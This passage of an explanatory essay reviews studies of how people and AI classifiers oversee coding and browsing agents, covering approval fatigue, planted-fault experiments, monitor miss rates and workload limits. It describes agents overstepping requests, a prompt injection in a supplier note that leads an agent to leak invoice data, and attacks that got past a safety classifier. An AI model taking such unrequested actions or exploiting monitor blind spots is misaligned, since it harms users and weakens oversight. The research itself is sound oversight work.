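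People who approve without looking don't necessarily trust the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the prompt did not make clear what the command would do in 31, with some cases involving both. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people don't report the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

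Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with its approval requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to look less closely when an agent asked for approval.

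Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts. All of this comes from developers' own accounts, and the sample was not representative.

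### Do reviewers get careless about agents' code?

Yu and colleagues used public records from software projects on GitHub in 2025. They compared the first tenth of each person's reviews of agents' code with the last tenth.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

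Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to about 39% in June, while approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about code in general.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they had a growing backlog, or they had got into the habit of approving. They favour habit under a growing workload, mainly because reviewers wrote 22% fewer inline comments. They argue that reviewers who simply trusted the agents more would approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly.

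However, comments are a poor measure of how thoroughly someone reads. Reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so a careful reviewer would also write fewer comments if the code got better. The fall in comments may also be little more than a consequence of the rise in approvals. Suppose that approvals carry no comments, and that every other review carries as many at the end as at the start. Reviews that did not approve the code fell from 72.1% of the total to 57.6%, which would reduce comments per review by:

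(72.1 − 57.6) ÷ 72.1 ≈ 20%

That is nearly the whole 22% fall. Some approvals presumably have comments, so this explanation accounts for somewhat less than that, but the comments are not strong independent evidence that people read less.

Yu and colleagues also did not measure workload. They inferred it from the median time between an agent submitting its code and a person reviewing it, which rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A backlog could cause that rise, but so could people giving agents' code a lower priority, or agents submitting it at night. One review of agents' code a week is not a heavy load in itself, although these people may have had plenty of other work. The vigilance decrement is also an unlikely explanation, because the reviews were days apart.

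The biggest gap is that nobody tracked code quality. The four main agents in the data all received updates in 2025. If the updates improved the agents, approval of their code should have risen while approval of people's code did not, which is what happened. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. But experience grows over time, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is too few to reliably separate the effect of experience from that of time. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

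The study shows that approval rose, but it can't show that reviewers missed more faults. Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, and 28% of reviewers became less approving over time. To learn whether checking got worse, researchers would need to plant faults in the code or follow approved changes to see how many caused problems later.

### What people catch when researchers plant the errors

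Anthropic's testers worked in a practice environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Three smaller experiments also measured how much people catch:

- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. Six of the actions broke a restriction that the user had set.
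- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.
- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. In two others, the checks failed visibly.

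| Experiment | What each person faced | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in a session | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | About 17% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | About 5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 12 prompts, 6 for forbidden actions | 45% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 18 prompts, 7 for unrequested actions | 60% |
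| Yan, prompts chosen by an AI model | 10 prompts, 7 for unrequested actions | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | 3 tasks, 1 with a hidden fault | 28% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | 3 tasks, 1 with a hidden fault | 51% |

Only Anthropic's test shows what happens as the number of prompts grows. The fall from 17% to 5% could be due to tiredness or habit. It also fits the low-prevalence effect, because a tester who had answered 50 ordinary prompts had little reason to expect a dangerous one. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, so the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

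Across the whole test, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had performed as well as the testers who saw the command early, they would have caught about 17%. With shorter sessions, then, people would have caught three or four more dangerous commands in every hundred and still approved about 83. The testers had nothing at stake, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic published the test to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be useful.

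People missed 40% to 72% of the faults in the other experiments, which were too short for tiredness to explain much. The rarity of faults can't explain Hossain and colleagues' results either, because half of the actions were forbidden. Their volunteers often lacked the information they needed. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so even a well-rested reviewer would see no reason in the prompt to refuse.

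The definition of a fault also matters. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as going beyond the task, and 88% of the people who reviewed each action individually allowed it. Many of them probably thought the call was helpful.

The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues rarely knew when they had missed a hidden fault. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix one. The time they spent was a better indicator than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

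They caught more in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, although practice may also have helped. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert only briefly. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases (the paper's other totals imply 13) when it came immediately after a task with failed checks, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and participants overall caught no more hidden faults after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, it resembles the short-lived benefit of bursts of frequent targets.

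### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out what would happen if reviewers became less reliable with every action they checked. In this model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C. After that:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (actions reviewed − C), but never less than 0.2

With C = 25, a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. A program scores 125 actions for risk, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the rest run. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions it was safest to send to the reviewer.

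| Actions reviewed before reliability falls (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest share of actions for the program to send to the reviewer is somewhere between too few, which lets dangerous actions run without review, and too many, which tires the reviewer into approving dangerous ones.

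Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no one has fitted to real reviewers. The reviewer in the model never takes a break, so reliability never recovers. The result also depends on where the dangerous actions fall in the list. If they were spread evenly, a reviewer with C = 25 who saw all 125 actions would miss about 51% of the dangerous ones. Turan's figure is 57%, so the dangerous actions probably came later than average.

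The actions were also deliberately difficult, including disguised commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous, although 52 of those only needed somebody's approval. In ordinary work almost every action is harmless, so sending every action to a reviewer would tire them for much less benefit. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show how many actions a real agent should refer to a person.

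The case for workload limits depends most on the assumption that a fresh reviewer misses nothing. In Turan's model with C = 25, five people who each reviewed 25 actions would catch everything, but in Anthropic's test, people who had seen few prompts caught about 17%. If real reviewers are closer to those in the test, dividing the work among more people would still leave most of the misses.

### Fewer prompts, or better-chosen ones

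The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often, and companies already build this into their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks.

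Yan's experiment tested whether fewer prompts make people more careful. Some participants were asked to approve or block each of 18 actions. For others, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that the user had not requested. With fewer prompts, these participants spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. They also had much more reason to be suspicious, since 70% of their prompts were for unrequested actions, compared with 39% for the first group. But they blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, while the first group blocked 60%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and there is no sign of an improvement.

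Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer's daily prompts fell from 200 to 20. It does suggest that people don't automatically use the extra time well.

### Grouping similar actions

Another way to reduce prompts is to let one decision cover many similar actions. Some coding agents let the user approve a type of command for the rest of a session. Yan tested a more systematic version, in which people set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they could allow such actions, never allow them or be asked each time.

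People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still got 10.9 prompts on average. They blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action. The people who set rules had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so overly generous rules were not the main cause of the low blocking rate.

People who had set rules may have felt that the system was already protecting them and looked less closely at what it sent them. Part of the gap in approvals at the prompts exists because anyone who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people who did get them were more permissive on average. But that can't explain all of it. For spending money, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask", and 61% of those 31 approved an unrequested $12 insurance policy. Among people without rules, 35% of those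 who were asked to approve every action individually approved the policy, as did 50% of those whose prompts an AI model had chosen. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules instead of at random.

### Approving a plan

An agent can also present a plan for approval before it starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about the plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished pull request.

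Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do engage with them. However, *Waypoint* (2026) reports that engineers approved 82% of the plans from another coding system, HULA, and notes that approval alone doesn't show how carefully anyone read a plan. Some users also treated the plan as a substitute for the work, and put less effort into reviewing the code because they assumed that the agent had followed the plan.

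That is risky because an agent can depart from a good plan. In the invoice example, "send the auditor the summary totals" would have been a sensible plan, and the problem arose only when the agent chose what to put in the file. Someone who approves a plan therefore still needs either to check the result against the plan or to approve the few steps that can't be undone.

### Showing what an action will do

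Hossain and colleagues changed the content of the prompts instead of their number. Each of four groups of 20 people saw one version.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
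| The action, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary, which might state that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, reduced forbidden approvals by about another eight percentage points, but with so few people, that further reduction could be due to chance. The summaries were also correct by design, whereas a real system would sometimes leave out the consequence that mattered.

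Summaries take longer to read than short descriptions. At 100 prompts a day, a developer would spend 55 minutes on prompts with summaries, compared with 27 on prompts with short descriptions. In 27 minutes, the developer could judge only about 49 prompts with summaries. Better prompts are therefore most practical when there are fewer of them. Limiting the number of approvals without improving the prompts could also backfire, since people could meet the limit by turning on automatic approval.

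A display that makes checking quicker does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. With the standard display, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping basket, when the agent had added only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the old display. Reviewers might therefore tell their company that the new display helps even if they miss as many errors as before.

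## Can an AI system do the second reading?

Laboratories were using machines to recheck Pap smears in the 1990s, and AI systems can now do similar work on AI outputs. They catch most faults that are visible in the item itself. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, an AI system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 14% of them. AI systems do worse when a fault depends on what the user wanted or when something is missing. A second AI system tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, so adding one helps less than you would expect from its score alone.

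### From rereading slides to choosing cells

AutoPap, the machine in the 2001 trial, reread slides that people had passed. Later machines process the slides before a person looks at them. ThinPrep selects fields of view, and Genius, a newer digital system, shows the reader images of cells that an AI algorithm has picked out. The reader can therefore easily miss a lesion that the machine left out.

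Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues compared Genius with ThinPrep in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (2025). A review took 70.1 seconds on average with Genius and 138.0 seconds with ThinPrep. Both systems agreed about equally well with the sign-out diagnosis, the laboratory's final report. People make that diagnosis, so the comparison can't show whether either system finds lesions that the laboratory missed. Neither this study nor the much larger Dallas study of a digital system included biopsies, so there is still little direct evidence on whether digital reading finds more disease.

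At 70 seconds per case, one person could review about 410 cases in eight hours, roughly twice the 200-slide limit that US rules set for work with the ThinPrep machine. Both figures assume that people can keep up the pace all day.

The UK's national screening advisers have not recommended digital cytology for routine use. IBMS's *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the professional body for biomedical scientists, cites a model in which Genius cuts the time to review and report a slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0. The model assumes that accuracy stays the same, so it provides no evidence about accuracy. Scotland has approved the technology in principle, provided that a validation study shows it is no less accurate than current practice.

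Meanwhile, a different test has replaced much of the reading. All four UK screening programmes now test samples for HPV first, and cytologists mainly read slides from women who have the virus. They have fewer slides to read, and a larger share of those should be abnormal, which ought to reduce the misses that rarity causes. The HPV test also looks for the virus instead of odd-looking cells, so a lesion that is hard to see isn't necessarily hard for the test to detect. Another reader of the same slide, human or machine, doesn't have that advantage. (A badly taken sample can still defeat both tests.)

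### Finding faults in code and papers

AI systems do best on small, self-contained items. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six current models whether short Python and Java programs met their written requirements. The models accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain and fix any fault, the rates were 0.8% and 5.9%. The study did not have people review the same programs for comparison.

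An earlier study reported far worse results for such models, partly because its code never ran the checks for one set of programs, which left errors in its labels. When Farrag's models had to explain and fix faults, they rejected 20.3% of the correct programs by the original labels, but only 5.9% by the corrected labels. Even after an audit of the labels, 79 programs labelled correct turned out to have defects.

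False alarms still matter when faults are rare. If 10 programs in 1,000 are faulty, these models would flag nearly all 10, along with about 37 correct ones.

Real projects are harder for AI reviewers than short exercises. According to *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), four AI code reviewers together passed only 41.5% of a benchmark's tests, although 84% of their comments were useful. OpenAI deliberately lets its code reviewer miss more problems so that it raises fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that interrupts them needlessly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

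That reviewer found more of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by OpenAI's own agent. The agent and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same kinds of mistakes, or the agent's bugs may be harder to find. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed.

Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee a repair. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a model from one company reviewed code by a model from another, and the system then revised the code. Of 40 completed runs, 36 failed the hidden tests before the review, and all 36 still failed after the revision. This was a small test on 12 tasks.

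Scientific papers are a useful comparison because they are long and their faults vary. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. Given the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models found 12%, 37% and 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers, so AI reviewers have no typical miss rate. Tools helped with errors that a model can't detect from the text alone. A system that had to fetch and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%.

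In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Seven were missed by every AI system tested, and all seven were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake.

*PRISM* (2026) also scored human reviews. One AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws in a pool, while human reviews mentioned 31%. Because the pool came from the reviews themselves, the measure favours reviewers who list everything, and people may leave out flaws they noticed but thought unimportant.

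| Test | Faults missed | False alarms | People on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag, short programs | 1.0% | 3.7% of correct programs | Not tested |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, best system in each field | 29% in astrophysics, 19% in machine learning | Under 10% for most systems | Not tested |
| Litvak, best system | 29% | Not measured | Not tested |
| *PRISM*, most thorough AI reviewer | 36% | At least 3.6% of the flaws it raised | Missed 69% |

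### Judging an agent's whole conversation

Companies often use an AI judge, a model that scores another model's work, to check agents that deal with customers. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an AI judge with human review of every conversation, and treated the human findings as the truth. The agent they tested took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 long conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the AI judge gave none of the conversations a failing grade.

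The judge had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the basket under brand voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use those scores, so better detection would not have changed which conversations passed.

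To detect some defects, the judge also has to compare several messages. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge has to check the allergy against what is in the basket, because the agent's last reply may look polite on its own.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested six models on 416 runs in which a clinical agent's actions contained a planted error. Judges distinguished faulty runs from correct ones much better when they saw what the patient record system had returned. The judge designed for medicine did worse than the general-purpose one and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Combining AI judges with a rule-based checker that could read the full record caught 97% of the errors, but that figure doesn't measure how often the combination would flag a correct action.

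### Approving or blocking an agent's actions

Claude Code's automated approval system works in two stages. A fast filter decides whether to stop an action, and a slower stage reconsiders only the actions the filter stopped. In Anthropic's published launch tests, the filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the slower stage added, the system missed 17% and blocked 0.4%.

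Claude Code does the opposite of Pap smear rescreening. To remove false alarms, it rereads what the first stage flagged, and it lets more dangerous actions through as a result.

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone later flagged, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

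*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent. The system refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure measures agreement with users, who often approve without looking, so some of the user-approved requests that the system refused may have deserved refusal.

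AI reviewers seem to have much more trouble when instructions are ambiguous. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes second-hand an outside test on deliberately vague tasks, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job. Claude Code's system let through 81% of the actions the test counted as dangerous. Of the 253 actions in the test, 93 never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows some kinds of action without checking them. I would treat the 81% figure as a warning about vague tasks, not as an estimate for ordinary work.

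| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | What counted as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% | Employees' refusals and later reports |
| Anthropic, 1,000 attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable | Synthetic attempts |
| Anthropic, 1,053 prompts | 11% (people missed 86%) | Not reported | Planted commands |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% | Synthetic cases and users' approvals |
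| besthub.dev, vague tasks | 81% | 19.8% | An AI model's labels, with human checks |

A classifier can also confuse the type of action with the permission to take it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested three models on 24 pairs in which the operation was the same but only one version was authorised. The models got both versions right in 4, 20 and 23 pairs.

### When two readers miss the same things

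Suppose that two readers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 20%, and the second reader adds nothing. For two readers with the same miss rate *e* and a correlation *r* between their errors:

share missed by both = *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

| Correlation between errors | Faults missed by both | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
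|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.21 | 7% | 63% |
| 0.56 | 13% | 35% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested AI judges on choices between two answers. Ten small open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone.

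Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, as in Farrag's study. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of items, each would appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, and two judges would appear to err together more than six times as often as expected by chance. Adding wrong labels at random hardly changed the correlation for the ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels matter much less than they would for accurate judges.

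It is unclear how much choosing a second reader from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. But in the newer study of judges, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

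Combining AI reviewers still helps if someone follows up on every fault that any of them raises, instead of taking a vote. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. But their false alarms also add up, and Litvak didn't count those. A check that works differently, such as the rule-based checker of clinical actions, may be a better second reader than another general-purpose model, just as an HPV test can add more than another look at the slide.

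### A person and an AI system

Anthropic's test of 1,053 prompts shows how far the errors of a person and an AI system overlap when they judge separately.

| | Classifier caught it | Classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person caught it | 137 | 6 |
| Person missed it | 800 | 110 |

If their errors were independent, the testers and the classifier would have missed about 100 of the same commands, slightly fewer than the actual 110. But the testers missed so many commands that adding their reviews to the classifier's raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful expert might catch far more of what the classifier misses.

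The testers made their decisions without seeing the classifier's verdict, so these figures don't measure what happens when a person sees it first. If an AI report misses 20% of faults and a person working alone would catch four-fifths of those, together they would miss 4% of all faults. But if a clean report makes the same person look less carefully and catch only two-fifths of the faults it missed, together they would miss 12%.

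*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) analyses this problem for journals that give reviewers an AI assessment of a manuscript. If both reviewers see the assessment, they may investigate the same issues and repeat the same mistakes. Giving it to only one can keep the other's view independent while still making use of the AI system. Whether this is the better choice depends on how the assessment changes reviewers' effort and whether they already use similar AI tools privately. If they do, giving them the journal's assessment could help by replacing some of that private use.

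This is an economic argument, not a trial. Gans suggests that journals could test it by randomly varying who receives the assessment and comparing how often reviewers disagree. Even a report that arrives after the reviews can influence them, because reviewers who know what it will cover may not check those issues themselves. Hiding the AI verdict may therefore not be enough for blind rescreening if the person knows exactly what the AI system will check.

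### Did human review cancel the gains from better models?

In *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, Fuqua (2026) cites a Yale trial as evidence that stronger models produce better work only until a human reviewer joins the process, but the trial didn't test review.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks, such as interpreting test results or revising a financial report, to do either without AI or with one of 13 chatbots. Experts graded the results out of seven. On the analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. The chatbots' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. But people who used a chatbot averaged about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong.

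That plateau was measured in participants who were writing their own submissions with a chatbot's help, not checking finished answers. Someone who asked the chatbot about only part of the task might never have seen an answer that would have scored 6. Participants also earned the same bonus for any grade of 5 or more, so they had little financial reason to improve work that would already earn a 5.

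The trial can't establish the claim in Merali's paper that people degrade the strongest models' work, because it compared separate answers instead of the same answer before and after editing. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a shorter account of the trial, Merali acknowledges that the cause is unknown and that the experiment was not designed to find it. People also kept some of the benefit of better models, since each year of progress cut the time they took by about 8%.

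To test the claim about review, researchers would need to send a random half of a set of finished AI answers to human reviewers, then have experts grade both halves without knowing which had been reviewed. They would also need to count the faults that reviewers removed and those they introduced.

### New versions and seeded checks

AI readers don't tire as people do. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked dangerous commands equally often however long the session had lasted. But its performance can change suddenly when the developer updates it.

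Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, found attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The update was a clear improvement overall, but someone who relied on the classifier to stop one particular action could have been worse off. For much the same reason, the IBMS wants laboratories to control, document and audit changes to the algorithms that help read slides.

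Seeded items suit AI readers well because each reading costs little. If a system misses 10% of faults, a test with 1,000 faulty items would measure that rate to within about two percentage points. An AI system could finish the test in hours, and the test could be repeated for every version, whereas routine rescreening would take years to measure one cytotechnologist's miss rate half as precisely.

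The test items need to be new, because developers may tune a system on any they have seen. They also need to resemble the faults that matter. Claude Code's system missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A test of only obvious attacks would have made its miss rate look about a third as high.

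## What would limits and blind rescreening look like for AI review, and what would they cost?

A practical scheme would limit the total reviewing time a day's items need, rather than the number of items, and would have a rule for items that nobody has time to review. Seeded items would measure how much reviewers miss. Second readings would go mainly to items where a mistake could do serious harm that someone can still prevent.

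| | Preference labelling | Content decisions | Agent approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts towards the limit | Words to read and facts to check | Length of the text or video, with a separate limit on disturbing material | Files, systems and people the action affects |
| Items above the limit | Wait, or the developer orders fewer | Go to another person, and doubtful posts reach fewer people meanwhile | The agent pauses, or software decides if the action is reversible |
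| Second reading | An independent label for a random sample, before training | A random sample, plus posts with large audiences | Before an irreversible action, and afterwards for a random sample of the rest |
| Seeded items | Pairs in which one answer contains an invented fact | Old posts with a settled ruling | Dangerous commands that can't actually run |

### What should the limit count?

Suppose someone who approves agents' actions can review at most 122 items a day. A typical day might bring 100 routine file changes at half a minute each, 20 code changes at ten minutes each and two database changes at 25 minutes each, which adds up to 300 minutes. But the same limit would allow 122 database changes, which would take more than 50 hours.

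A limit on hours alone doesn't work either, because someone could approve 500 actions in an hour without breaking it. A better unit is the standard minute. The company measures how long careful reviewers need for each kind of item, then adds up those times for the items a person reviews, however quickly that person works. A limit of 300 standard minutes in a six-hour shift would leave an hour for breaks. If the limit is lower for shorter shifts, as it is for Pap smears, it also restricts how fast people can work.

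For items that vary in size, Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a score that software can calculate without judging the content:

score = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

Each *x* is a count, such as the number of files changed, divided by the median for similar items. Each *w* is a weight for how strongly that count affects review time. With weights of 1, a code change with twice the median number of files and three times the median number of lines scores 6. A count below the median never lowers the score, so few files can't offset many lines.

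Naito suggests estimating the weights from recorded review times, but nobody has validated such a score. The times should come from people who had no quota, because rushed reviews would make the limit too high. People may also learn to exploit the score. Naito cites the European Patent Office, which began charging for extra claims in 2008. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

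Patent examination also provides some evidence that time matters for complicated judgements. According to Naito, examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted, and they then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

### How high should the limit be?

Published proposals recommend limits without giving numbers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists a maximum quota for each shift in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist also includes "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions, and keeping oversight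 work free of other tasks. It is meant for self-assessment and does not test legal compliance.

A company could find its own workload limit by experiment. Naito suggests plotting errors against daily workload and keeping the workload below the point where errors start to rise. But busy days may differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the company would do better to assign the pace at random and plant the same kinds of fault at each pace. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, it would need about 290 planted faults at each of two paces, or 29 per reviewer at each pace if it has ten reviewers.

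Everyone could start with the limit this experiment supports, and a supervisor could lower it for someone who misses far more than others. If one fault were seeded for every 100 real items, a moderator who reads 150 posts a day would see about 190 seeded faults in six months, enough to measure a miss rate of 20% to within about six percentage points. Someone who reviews 60 agent actions a day would see about 75, which gives a margin of nine points. Supervisors could therefore adjust personal limits for large differences between reviewers, but not for small ones.

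Breaks also need a rule for work that arrives during them. If an agent keeps sending requests while its reviewer is at lunch, the reviewer will come back to a backlog and may rush through it, so the agent has to pause or send its requests to another reviewer. Time that labellers spend waiting unpaid for their next task shouldn't count as a break.

### Where do the extra items go?

Suppose that ten moderators review 1,800 posts a day, 180 each, at two minutes a post. The company introduces a limit of 150 posts each, which gives them 2.4 minutes a post. The team now reviews 1,500 posts a day, and 300 are left over. If these wait, the backlog grows according to a simple rule:

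tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + new posts − posts reviewed

After 20 working days, 6,000 posts are waiting, or four days' work. The limit has moved the problem from the reviewers to the queue.

The company could instead publish the extra posts without review. Suppose that 1% of posts break the rules, and that the slower pace raises the reviewers' sensitivity from 80% to 90%. (That improvement is invented, and nobody has measured the effect of such a limit on moderators.)

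| What the company does | Faulty posts missed per day |
|---|---|
| Sets no limit | 3.6 |
| Sets the limit and publishes 300 random posts unreviewed | 4.5 |
| Sets the limit and lets software publish 300 low-risk posts, 0.2% of them faulty | 2.3 |
| Sets the limit and hires enough people to review everything | 1.8 |

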